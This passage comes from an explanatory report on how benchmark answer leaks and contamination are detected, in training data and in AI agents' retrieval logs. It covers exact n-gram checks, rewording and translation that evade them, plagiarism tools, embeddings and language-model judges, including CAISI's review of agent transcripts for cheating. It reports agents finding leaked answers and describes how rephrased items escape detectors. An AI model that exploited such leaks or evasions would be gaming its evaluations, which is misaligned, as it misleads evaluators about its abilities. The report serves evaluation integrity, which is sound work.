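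| Described in an English sentence | None | Not code |

The check misses even some type 1 clones, the easiest for specialised tools to find. If a tutorial explains every line of a program in a comment, the comments separate each line's tokens from the next line's, so lines with fewer than ten tokens can't produce a match. Statements that never run, known as "dead code", can also interrupt matching sequences. Yang, Chiang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that real code collections contain some dead code, which seldom changes what a program does but helps a copy escape detection.

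Renaming variables can leave the most useful information unchanged. Gymnasium's CartPole program sets `self.gravity = 9.8`, `self.masscart = 1.0` and `self.masspole = 0.1`. A tutorial might set `g = 9.8`, `m_cart = 1.0` and `m_pole = 0.1`. Both versions contain the three numbers an agent needs, but the longest run they share is two tokens, such as `= 9.8`.

The order of conditions and effects doesn't matter in PDDL, so a leaked solution can list them in a different order and still be correct. Many Python statements can also be reordered, such as the lines that set CartPole's constants. Researchers disagree on whether reordered code is a type 3 or type 4 clone.

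A version in another programming language may share no tokens with the original at all. This Python function does the same as the pick-up action:

```python
def pick_up(state, b):
    if b in state.clear and b in state.on_table and state.holding is None:
        state.on_table.remove(b)
        state.clear.remove(b)
        state.holding = b
```

Translation between human languages changes code less than it changes prose. The translator replaces a program's names and comments but has to keep the keywords, so the Spanish version of the pick-up action still shares `:parameters (?x) :precondition (and` with the original. Translating a written answer replaces almost every word except numbers and proper names.

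Prose descriptions are hardest to classify because, like the Wikipedia passages behind SQuAD, they may be what the agent is supposed to find. If the official documentation lists every rule and constant of an environment, the Deep Researcher in *Agent2World* can legitimately find much of the solution there. But a walkthrough of a hacking challenge is a leak even if it never quotes the flag, because the agent was supposed to work out the steps itself.

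### Answers shorter than ten tokens

The check can't detect a leaked answer shorter than ten tokens, so it misses option letters, numbers, most names and the flags in hacking challenges. On a benchmark with only such answers, it would report no matches even if the agent had read the whole answer key before every question.

Shortening the sequence to fit the answer does not solve the problem, because a search for the single token "C" or "4" would match nearly every log, whether or not the page answered the question.

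Xu and colleagues therefore searched for the questions rather than the answers, because questions are usually long enough to identify a test item. But a page can repeat a question without answering it, or give the answer without repeating the question. Yang and colleagues found an example of the latter in FLAN, a training dataset. The answer to an MMLU question about the type of meat on a traditional Reuben sandwich is "corned beef". The training text includes the phrase "composed of corned beef, Swiss cheese" in a description of the sandwich, followed by a differently worded question about the meat. It shares no two consecutive tokens with the MMLU question. Even a search for the two-token answer would fail, because splitting at whitespace leaves a comma attached to "beef".

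Questions can also be too short. The MATH benchmark problem "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" has nine tokens, so the check would miss even an exact copy. Yang and colleagues found a reworded version of it in the benchmark's own training split.

If an answer has 10 to 19 tokens, changing one token can remove every match. An answer of exactly ten tokens has only one ten-token sequence, so any change removes the match. An answer of 19 tokens has ten such sequences, but all of them include the tenth token, so changing that token removes every match. This matters for written answers of a sentence or two and for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where the correct repair may be a single line of code.

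### What rephrased test items do to scores

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested whether a model could benefit from test items that it had seen only in altered form. They had a language model such as GPT-4 rewrite the items, replacing words with synonyms and rearranging sentences in text, and changing names, style and implementation in code. One rewritten maths problem, about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, keeps all the original's numbers but shares at most four consecutive words with it, such as "muffins for her friends".

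The researchers then trained models on the altered items and tested them on the originals. Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows how the benefit changed with how much the altered items differed from the originals on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. It gives the share of tasks that two sizes of CodeLlama, Meta's programming model, solved at the first attempt.

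| Training material | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No test items | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Solutions translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Solutions translated into five programming languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Solutions rephrased in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Original solutions | 100% | 100% |

Rewording reduced the benefit but never removed it. For the larger model, seeing the solutions only in C still added 12 percentage points.

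To test detectors, the researchers made sets of 200 pairs of texts. Half paired a test item with its altered version, and the other half were random. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and ranges from 0 to 1. A ten-gram check scored 0 on English paraphrases and Chinese translations of MMLU questions, and on HumanEval solutions that the researchers had rephrased in Python or translated into C or JavaScript. This means the check caught none of the altered items in these sets.

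The zeros come from rewrites selected to evade a detector such as an n-gram check. If the detector recognised a rewrite, the researchers had the model try again, and they dropped the item if it kept failing. A ten-gram check was therefore bound to do badly on the items that remained. The experiment shows that undetectable versions are easy to produce and useful to a model, but not what share of the reworded solutions on the web are undetectable.

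The same check also produced false alarms. On exact copies of MMLU questions, it scored 0.926 for abstract algebra and 0.816 for US history. If it caught all 100 copies in each subject, these scores imply that it also flagged 16 of the 100 random pairs in algebra and 45 in history. One cause, according to the paper, is that unrelated algebra questions can have the same list of options, from "True, True" to "False, True", which is more than ten tokens long. A ten-token minimum can therefore be short enough to flag unrelated questions and still miss every reworded copy.

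Rewording can defeat some checks that do not compare texts. Xiao and Cheng compared models' scores on original and paraphrased questions. Their check flagged most of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the original test, but none of the eight trained on the paraphrased test, because those models had memorised the paraphrase.

### How common reworded solutions are

Reworded solutions also occur when nobody is trying to evade a detector. Yang and colleagues used a language model to compare HumanEval with public training datasets. They found reworded versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 tasks in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of open-source code, and 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises that an OpenAI model generated. One HumanEval task is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, which the reference solution does in one line with Python's `sum` function. The CodeAlpaca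 version uses a loop and a different function name.

In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such material on a larger scale, in about 260 gigabytes of text used to train Olmo 3. This text included 1% of the data from the first training stage and all the data from the later stages. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example with the same meaning as a test item but different wording, and call the resulting problem soft contamination. For each test item, they had a language model examine the 100 most similar training examples.

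Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data for every task they checked in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Olmo 3's developers had already tried to remove test items from the data using n-gram matching. One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution uses a loop and a stack, while the duplicate calls itself on every inner list. Both are correct, and a programmer could have written either without knowing the other.

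Many semantic duplicates are therefore probably not copies. Thousands of people have had to flatten a list, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates. An independent solution to the same task is as useful to an agent with web access as a copy, but the difference affects what an evaluator should call a leak. By CAISI's standard, a shortcut counts only if it would not be available in the real situation, and a programmer who needs to flatten a list can look up how to do it.

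Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) obtained a much lower figure in *SoftMatcha 2*. Their search engine finds approximate matches for a phrase, allowing similar words and small insertions and deletions. They cut 2,564 test questions from seven benchmarks into ten-token windows and searched 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web pages. They counted a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its windows had a match.

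Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and approximate matching flagged another 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real. Eighteen of these had the same meaning as the test question, with differences as small as an added comma. The other 11 had the same structure but different details. For example, one MATH problem is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. A web page explains how to solve the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19. The two texts share at most six consecutive words. An agent that found the page would learn the method but not the answer, because the answer to the test problem is 18 and the answer on the page is 79.

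The check in *Agent2World* would catch some of the 36 cases, because it requires only one matching run of ten tokens. An added comma breaks at most ten windows, which can bring a short question below the 80% threshold and still leave one such run intact.

Approximate matching by Yoneda and colleagues added only 1.4% of the questions, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for at least three quarters of theirs. The two studies used different benchmarks and training data, but their different definitions of a duplicate probably explain most of the gap. Yoneda and colleagues compare texts word by word and in order, so they say they cannot match "U.S." with "United States". Spiesberger and colleagues count any text that poses or solves an equivalent task, whatever its wording. This suggests that most reworded material differs greatly in wording from the original, so a slightly more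 tolerant text search would find only a small part of it.

### Does a reworded duplicate give away the answer?

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much models gain from semantic duplicates. They produced duplicates for half of each benchmark, added worked solutions from a stronger model, and trained Olmo 3 on them. They then tested it on the original version of that half ("seen") and on the other half ("unseen"). MuSR asks questions about short stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. Ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates.

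| Benchmark | Before training | Seen items, after exact duplicates | Seen items, after semantic duplicates | Unseen items, after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped about as much as exact ones. On MBPP, they helped half as much. On ZebraLogic, they either barely helped or did harm, possibly because the altered puzzles and their worked solutions differed too much from the test.

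The last two columns matter most for leaked answers. With reworded duplicates, the model improved almost as much on MuSR and MBPP items for which it had seen no duplicate as on items for which it had. It had apparently learned how to handle that kind of task, and seeing a reworded version of a particular item added at most 1.5 percentage points. Exact duplicates of MBPP tasks, by contrast, raised the score by 16.6 points on seen items and only 2.4 on unseen items. In this experiment, rewording removed most of the benefit of having seen a specific solution.

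The researchers then mixed duplicates into ordinary training data at a rate based on their findings for MBPP. They replaced 5% of 10,000 training examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. Compared with the same model trained on clean data, Olmo 3 scored 16.9 points higher on the seen questions and 11.4 points higher on the unseen ones. Two Qwen models gained 13.2 and 15.3 points on seen questions and 9.9 and 11.4 on unseen ones. The gap between seen and unseen questions, about 3 to 6 points, roughly measures what the specific duplicates contributed.

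The gains mostly did not extend to other benchmarks of the same kind, although training on duplicates of MBPP did raise scores on HumanEval. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), another version of the paper, also reports this exception. Yang and colleagues trained on altered versions of the whole test, so they had no unseen half to show how much of their gains came from knowing the answers and how much from practice.

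### Translated test items

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated three multiple-choice benchmarks into seven languages and trained two models on the translations, one benchmark and one language at a time. They then tested the models on the English originals. Scores rose in 35 of the 42 combinations of model, benchmark and language.

The gains varied widely. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters rose from 63.8% to 80.6% on MMLU after training on a Spanish translation, but only to 65.3% after training on a German one. On MathQA, a set of maths problems, its score rose from 42.0% to between 81.7% and 95.1%, depending on the language. All seven declines were on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers suspect poor translations, since they had used the 8-billion-parameter model to translate. European languages usually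 led to larger gains than Chinese, Japanese and Korean, perhaps because they share more vocabulary with English.

Yao and colleagues tried three existing methods of detecting memorised test items from a model's output or probabilities. One of them prompts the model to continue a question and measures how many n-grams of the continuation match the real answer options. Llama 3 reproduced 10% of these n-grams before training, 73% after training on the English version of MMLU, and less than 5% after training on translations. This method would therefore have rated the models trained on translations as the least contaminated.

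In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on English data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items in Arabic. All four models improved on the English version of MMLU with each increase in the Arabic share.

| Model | No Arabic test items | All test items in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
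| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

Two methods for detecting memorised English text mostly missed the exposure. One hides a wrong answer option and has the model fill it in, which gave a clear signal only for Llama. The other checks for unusually confident predictions of the test's wording and did no better than chance on MMLU.

The evidence for a leak effect is weaker here than in the study by Yao and colleagues. Abbas and colleagues added the Arabic items to a fixed amount of English data, so the models with more exposure also received more training, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have come from learning to answer in the right format. XQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer with each question, so a model has less to gain from a leaked answer.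 Results on it were mixed, and Mistral's score fell from 0.30 to 0.11 at full exposure.

### Why rewording may protect less during a search

All of these experiments concern training data. No study seems to have compared the effects of the same reworded solutions in training data and in search results. The claim that rewording protects a score even less when an agent finds the solution during the test is therefore an inference.

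A reworded solution can still help an agent, mainly because the agent doesn't have to remember it. A model that saw the solution in training has to recall it later when asked a differently worded question, and the MBPP results suggest that it often can't. An agent has the page in its context when it writes its answer. If the page uses `?b` and the task requires `?x`, the agent can replace one with the other. Current models also routinely translate between human languages and between programming languages. In *Agent2World*, the Model Developer could run its program and correct conversion mistakes.

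The best direct evidence comes from an experiment that gave models solutions in prose. Organisers of programming contests often write an "editorial", which explains in ordinary language how to solve a problem and why the method works. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, collected 83 contest problems with editorials by the people who had set or tested them. They chose contests that the major programming sites do not host, to reduce the chance that models had memorised the problems. Nineteen models wrote programs with and without the editorial.

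| Problems | Solved without editorial | Solved with editorial |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 41.3% | 59.9% |
| Middle third | 22.2% | 39.1% |
| Hardest third | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| All | 23.2% | 37.7% |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, went from 56 solved problems to 69, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from 14 to 40. In a third condition, the models first wrote their own editorials, which made no difference on average (23.1%). The gain therefore came from the information in the expert's text and not from planning in prose before writing code. The models received no training on the editorials and saw each one only once.

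A ten-token comparison between an editorial and a reference program in C++ would almost certainly find no match unless the editorial quoted code. An agent that found an editorial without code online could score substantially higher without the check flagging anything in its retrieval log.

Hadhoud and colleagues handed the models the right text, so their experiment does not settle how much agents gain in practice. An agent has to find the text first, and rewording can make that harder. A search in English may miss an Arabic page, and a search for a benchmark's exact wording may miss a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues suspect that language had a similar effect on Step Deep Research, a commercial agent whose search system is geared towards Chinese. It visited pages with the question and answer for 9 of 100 MedQA questions, compared with 60 for Google's agent. A difference in language may therefore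 keep a leaked page out of the search results, but it offers little protection once the agent has opened the page.

Models can also fail to use a solution they have. Even with the editorial, the average model failed on more than 60% of the problems because its program was wrong or too slow. A page with working code in another language would make such failures less likely than a page of prose would.

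Exam sites often list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, so the letter on the page may be wrong for the test. Wang and colleagues report that this could mislead the agent at first, but that it might correct its answer after one or two more steps. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct one step after 79% of explicit leaks, and by the end it had correctly answered 95% of the affected questions. Part of this later improvement may come from having more time to work on the question.

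### The missing measurement

There appears to be no published measurement of how many leaks in agents' search logs the ten-token check catches. The closest figure is the 83.3% for Wang and colleagues' language-model detector. They instructed it to flag a page only if the page repeated long stretches of the question word for word and also gave the correct answer. Pages did not count if they had a similar question with the patient's age changed, or general medical text from which the agent could deduce the answer.

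This definition suited their purpose because it kept ordinary medical research from counting as cheating. But it also excludes pages that paraphrase the question and give the answer. So the leak rates they report, such as 24% for MedMCQA, leave out most reworded leaks, and the 83.3% doesn't measure how well their detector would find them.

For long reference solutions, the sensitivity of the ten-token check depends mainly on the share of leaked solutions retrieved by agents that are verbatim copies. We can't estimate that share from the training-data studies, because a search engine selects pages by their relevance to a query, while a training set includes whatever its developers collected.

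## Which methods find leaks that exact matching misses?

The renamed Blocks World action shares at most five consecutive tokens with the original, but it is easy to find once a program treats `?x` and `?b` as the same. Every alternative to exact matching ignores some differences between texts. A method that ignores more differences can find more reworded leaks, but it also flags more pages that merely resemble the solution.

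### Normalising code before comparing it

An evaluator can keep the ten-token check and clean up both texts first, a step known as normalisation:

1. Delete the comments.
2. Make every bracket, comma and operator a separate token.
3. Replace every variable name with a placeholder such as `VAR`.
4. Look for shared runs as before.

The original pick-up action has 23 tokens when split at whitespace and 51 when each bracket is a separate token. The renamed version becomes the same 51 tokens, so all 42 of its ten-token runs match. Differences in spacing no longer prevent a match either.

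However, each token now covers less text. Ten whitespace tokens of the action correspond to about 22 normalised ones, so an evaluator who keeps n = 10 will flag much shorter matches. The standard opening of an action with two objects grows from nine tokens to 12, so it would cause a false alarm whatever the variables are called. The minimum length therefore has to rise with the number of tokens.

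Replacing every variable with the same placeholder can also erase a real difference. In Blocks World, `(on ?x ?y)` and `(on ?y ?x)` put different blocks on top, but both become `( on VAR VAR )`. Numbering the variables in order of appearance preserves the difference, though listing the conditions in another order can then change the numbers. Constants should stay unchanged, because a value such as CartPole's 0.20943951 is often the most distinctive token in a program. Replacing the names of facts such as `clear` and `holding` would make the Spanish translation match, but it would also produce matches with many unrelated actions that have the same number of conditions.

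Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, tested a milder clean-up on Java programs. They removed comments, extra whitespace and import lines but left variable names alone. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen copied pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen independent pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One of the methods, CrystalBLEU, compares short n-grams after discarding the most common ones. For copies with renamed variables, functions or classes, the clean-up raised its AUROC from 0.930 to 0.986.

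### Comparing the structure of programs

Plagiarism detectors for code compare syntax trees, which represent a program as nested parts, such as a function that contains a loop that contains an assignment. *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (2024) describes Dolos, an open-source tool that teachers use to compare students' programs. Dolos parses each file into a syntax tree, masks details such as variable and function names, and writes the tree out as a sequence of tokens.

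Dolos then reduces this sequence to a small set of fingerprints with the winnowing algorithm. It converts every run of a fixed number of tokens into a number called a hash, then slides a window over the hashes and stores the lowest one at each position. Suppose nine consecutive runs have the hashes 58, 31, 76, 12, 45, 90, 27, 64 and 83. With a window of four, the lowest hash is 12 in the first four positions and 27 in the last two, so Dolos stores only 12 and 27. A copy of the passage produces the same two fingerprints anywhere in the file, so moving whole functions around does not hide it.

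MOSS, another plagiarism detector, applies winnowing to characters instead of syntax trees. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), MOSS first strips comments and whitespace. When it searches its index, it ignores the most frequent hashes and starts with the rarest, which point to the fewest candidate files.

Ebrahim and Joy tested Dolos and a similar tool, JPlag, on copied and independent Java programs from programming contests and introductory courses. The table gives the AUROC for increasingly deep changes.

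| Change to the copied program | Dolos | JPlag |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, indentation or spacing | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Names of variables, functions or classes | 0.983 | 0.963 |
| Declarations added, removed or reordered | 0.938 | 0.887 |
| Functions split, merged or given new parameters | 0.842 | 0.739 |
| Loops and conditions replaced with equivalents | 0.790 | 0.650 |
| Decision logic rewritten | 0.690 | 0.514 |

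Renaming easily defeats the exact check, but both tools handle it well. JPlag does hardly better than guessing when the logic has been rewritten. The study did not include copies in a different programming language. These tools would probably miss such copies because each language has its own kinds of syntax tree.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) used Dolos to check agents for plagiarism. The benchmark consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build accurate predictive models, and its rules prohibit agents from viewing other people's solutions. The researchers compared the agents' submitted code with the top 50 public notebooks for each contest, using runs of 23 tokens. They planned to have people review any file with a similarity above 60%, but no medal-winning submission reached that level.

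Because this procedure examines the agent's own code, it cannot show whether the agent retrieved a solution or recalled it from memory. To check retrieval, an evaluator would have to use Dolos to compare the reference solution with the code in the retrieval log. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to detect reuse of high-level strategies, such as a winner's choice of model and data preparation.

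A threshold of 60% can miss small files copied whole. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) explain in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* that Dolos divides the shared part by the combined content of both files. If a page with 2,000 tokens of code includes all 200 tokens of a reference solution, the score is 10%. They therefore measured containment, the share of the smaller file that also occurs in the larger one, which is 100% in this example.

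The study compared 1,350 human solutions with one another to set thresholds for suspicious similarity. It flagged an agent's program only if its containment and its longest matching run both exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of distinct human solutions. None of 924,750 comparisons met both conditions. The limit for containment was 14.3%, so a program that took a tenth of its code from a notebook would have passed, however long the copied stretch was. The general approach would suit retrieval logs well, because independent solutions show how much similarity to expect without copying.

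All these tools need code they can parse, but web pages often contain code with missing lines or code mixed with explanations. A tool for Java or Python also cannot parse PDDL without a suitable grammar.

### Matching text approximately

Questions and written answers have no syntax tree, so detectors for prose relax the comparison of words or characters instead. To find test questions in retrieved pages, Wang and colleagues divided the length of the longest common substring, the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page and the question share, by the length of the question. If a question has 600 characters and a page contains 540 of them in a row, the score is 0.9. Unlike a fixed ten-token minimum, this score distinguishes a nearly complete question from a stock phrase. But changing one word in the middle of the question cuts the score to about 0.5. The researchers checked the accuracy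 of their answer detector, but not of this question detector.

Alignment works better when edits are scattered. It pairs up the tokens of two texts in order, leaves gaps where one text has extra tokens, and counts the differences. The renamed pick-up action differs from the original in only 26% of its tokens by this count.

Aligning every pair of texts takes a lot of computing, so developers often use exact matching to choose the candidates. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, describes using this procedure to remove test questions from training data. The developers first selected training texts that shared any run of eight tokens with a test question. They then aligned each pair and removed the training text if the difference was at most 0.5 on a normalised scale. A copy with every eighth token changed never reaches the alignment, because it shares no run of eight tokens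 with the original. A retrieval log is small enough that an evaluator could skip the exact matching and align every pair.

SoftMatcha 2, the search engine whose approximate matching added 36 questions to those found by exact matching, also tolerates changes of wording. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that the software learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words used in similar contexts, such as "gold" and "bronze", have similar vectors. If cᵢ is the similarity between the words in position i, two phrases of equal length have the similarity

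1 − log_β [1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)], with β = 10,000.

The score is close to the similarity of the worst-matching pair of words, and each further mismatch lowers it slightly. Yoneda and colleagues give the example of "gold medal" and "bronze medals". The word pairs have similarities of 0.63 and 0.85, and the phrases have a score of 0.62, just above the 0.6 threshold the researchers used to detect contamination. When a word is inserted or deleted, the software multiplies the score by a penalty, which lowers it only slightly for words like "the".

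The search had a precision of 81% on the 36 additional questions, but nobody knows how many cases it missed. The method also works better on prose than on programs, because a variable such as `?b` has no stable meaning for a learned vector to represent.

None of these techniques can recognise a full paraphrase or a translation, and giving rare n-grams more weight doesn't help. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, scored matches this way and required short test items to match more closely than long ones. It reports that its scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

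### Comparing meaning with embeddings

An embedding is a vector for a whole passage instead of a single word. A neural network produces it after training on many examples, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. To compare two passages, a program usually calculates the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

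An evaluator would cut each retrieved page into chunks, compute an embedding vector for each chunk and for the reference solution, and flag chunks whose cosine similarity to the solution is above a chosen threshold. A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. This method can match texts that share no words, so it can connect a Spanish page with an English answer, or a loop with a one-line function that does the same job.

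Embeddings mainly capture what a passage is about, so they also produce many false alarms. A CartPole tutorial that explains how to train an agent and a page that contains the simulation's source code both discuss carts, poles, angles and forces. Their vectors may be close even though only one page gives away the solution. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two language models from Nvidia, notes that embeddings capture paraphrases effectively but that similar style can also bias the result.

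In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) compared embeddings with other rules for finding benchmark problems in 16 collections of mathematical training problems, using the same data for each method. Two reviewers independently labelled 594 pairs, each with a training problem and a benchmark problem, without seeing similarity scores. They counted a pair as a leak if the problems were the same, even if reworded, or if the training item revealed the solution. The same problem with different numbers did not count. The table shows the results for 146 pairs set aside for the final test.

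| Rule for flagging a pair | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem matches exactly or almost exactly after clean-up | 100% | 7% |
| The rule above, or a large overlap in wording | 70% | 30% |
| Either text rule, or cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Either text rule, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Either text rule, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Text rules combined with a language-model judge | 98% | 98% |

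Lowering the cosine threshold to 0.80 caught nearly every leak, but five of every six flagged pairs were not leaks. In a separate sample of 80 training problems, this threshold would have removed 59, and the reviewers found that at least 52 of those 59 were not leaks. Competition problems often reuse a template with new numbers, which barely changes the embedding but changes the answer.

No threshold worked reliably on all the data. A cosine of at least 0.95 gave a precision of 82% on the final test but only 21% on the other 448 pairs. The recall figures are also somewhat too high for every rule, because they count only leaks among pairs that at least one automatic comparison had selected as candidates.

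False alarms are likely to be even more common in a retrieval log, where almost every page is about the right subject.

Brilliantov and colleagues tried to correct for such general similarity. They split each program into chunks, matched each chunk to the most similar one in the other program, and averaged the similarity scores in both directions. They then subtracted 0.504, the median similarity between programs for different contests, from every score. Before the subtraction, the median similarity between the agent's programs and human solutions to the same contest was 0.638, almost the same as the 0.634 between two human solutions. At the 95th percentile, where copies would show up, the agent's programs scored lower (0.726 against 0.778). An average over all chunks can still hide a short copied passage, so an evaluator looking for one should also examine the highest-scoring chunk.

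Embeddings of code can fail even at simple comparisons. Ebrahim and Joy tested CodeBERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens in context, and it scored both copied and independent programs above 0.99. On unprocessed programs with renamed variables, its AUROC was 0.453, slightly worse than guessing. It also cut off every program after 512 tokens. These results cover only one older model, and newer ones may do better.

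### Testing whether two solutions are equivalent

Formal solutions allow a stricter comparison, because a computer can check whether they mean the same thing. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating ordinary language into PDDL, does this for problem files, which state the starting situation and goal of a planning task. Its software converts each file into graphs with a node for every object and fact, and edges connecting the facts to the objects they concern. Two files count as equivalent if their graphs are isomorphic, meaning that their nodes can be paired one to one so that all connections, types and labels match.

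One file might start with block `a` on block `b` and have the goal of putting `b` on `a`, while another describes the same task with blocks called `red` and `blue`. The texts differ, but the graphs have the same shape. The order of the facts doesn't affect the graph either, so the method can still match two files after renaming or reordering, both of which defeat exact matching.

It would need changes for Text2World, whose reference solutions define actions instead of individual problems. An evaluator could turn each action into a set of conditions and a set of effects, then look for a consistent renaming of variables that makes the sets equal. The lecturer's pick-up action would match after renaming `?b` to `?x`, even with its conditions in reverse order.

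The Spanish version would match only if the evaluator also allowed the names of facts to change, but this can produce coincidental matches. For example, an action for boarding a ferry might require the passenger to be waiting and at the dock, and the ferry to be empty. Afterwards, those three facts are false and the passenger is aboard. Apart from its names, this action is identical to pick-up. A match between two complete models with many actions would be far stronger evidence than a match between single actions.

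For Python, an evaluator can run the code from a page and check whether it behaves like the reference program. Given the same starting state and actions, both programs should predict the same next states and rewards. This works even if the page's code is in another language. If the code passes the benchmark's own tests, the page contains a working solution, no matter how little its text resembles the reference.

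But the evaluator first has to extract runnable code from the page. A fragment may lack its import lines, use an old version of a library or expect its inputs in a different format. Fixing these problems takes time, and a language model that repairs the code might itself supply the missing part of the solution. A program with one wrong constant may fail the tests even though it reveals the rest of the solution. Two programs can also agree on every tested case and differ on others. Even full equivalence does not show that one program was copied from the other, since all correct solutions should behave alike.

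### Using language models as judges

A language model can read a page and decide whether it reveals the answer, even if the page uses other words, another language or no code. The evaluator gives the model the task, the reference solution, the retrieved text and a definition of a leak. The model returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation.

Wang and colleagues used such a judge alongside the longest common substring and a list of suspicious web addresses. The list included data hosts, exam sites, benchmark names and one research article known to contain leaked questions. Checking addresses against the list requires no page text, but the researchers acknowledge that it misses sites they had not thought of.

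Their judge was DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model. Its 83.3% recall and 100% precision on Medbullets were calculated from very few leaks. On MedQA, people reviewed only the cases the judge had flagged, so the researchers could calculate precision but not recall. They report that precision as 94.85% in one place and 94.87% in another, and the second figure fits 37 correct flags out of 39. Running the judge on about 7,000 questions cost $221, or roughly three cents per question.

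This judge required long verbatim stretches of the question, but other developers use broader definitions. The judge in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* distinguishes direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods from similarity of style. In Xin's comparison, combining a judge with text rules gave 98% precision and recall, the only result high on both measures. However, Xin tested mathematical problems from training data, so the judge may do less well on programs or long web pages.

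A training set is too large for a judge to compare every document with every test item. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test item and passed only those to a judge. The Nvidia team selected candidates with embeddings and a second similarity measure, then used its judge to decide which to remove. It removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the total. Those samples matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. An evaluator with 151 retrieval logs could skip this preselection and show the judge every page.

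Judges can also raise false alarms. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, check the logs of medal-winning runs in MLE-bench for access to unauthorised resources, help from other language models, and predictions written by hand. It flagged 14.1% of the strongest agent's medal-winning runs for predictions written by hand. People reviewed the flagged runs and found that every flag in the study was wrong. Current models are much more capable, but the result shows why evaluators should check a sample of a judge's verdicts before accepting them.

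### CAISI's panel of reviewers

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a panel of three different models. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes what each reviewer receives:

- a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore
- the full transcript, including the agent's commands and their output, which can reveal leaks outside the search tool
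- the agent's score and the intended solution, such as the official repair in SWE-bench or the walkthrough in Cybench

Each reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 for any cheating it detects, along with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also mark cheating that led directly to a successful solution. The system combines the scores, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5.

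Without the intended solution, the reviewers raised false alarms on hacking challenges. Designers of these challenges hide flags in many ways, so a legitimate route could look like a shortcut. Adding the walkthroughs and solution files made the reviewers significantly more reliable. CAISI also found that clearer rules in the agents' instructions reduced false alarms, probably because the reviewers no longer had to guess what the rules allowed.

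CAISI deliberately had its model reviewers flag too much at first, for example every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged cases and refined the criteria, using disagreements between the models to find unclear rules. Starting broad makes sense because people can dismiss false alarms when they read them but never see the cases that aren't flagged.

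Averaging the scores of several models reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes, but it can also miss a leak that only one model detects. If one model gives a leak a confidence of 10 and the other two give it 3 and 1, the average is 4.7, which is below the threshold. The models may also all miss the same kinds of leaks, and the human review could not measure how many they missed because it covered only flagged cases.

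### Where exact matching is still better

Anyone with the same texts and code can reproduce the result of an exact check years later, but a model judge's verdict may change when someone repeats the request, rewrites the instructions or switches to a newer model. Even if the judge's settings are fixed, evaluators need human labels to measure how often it is right, and that measurement applies only to the kind of material in the labeled sample.

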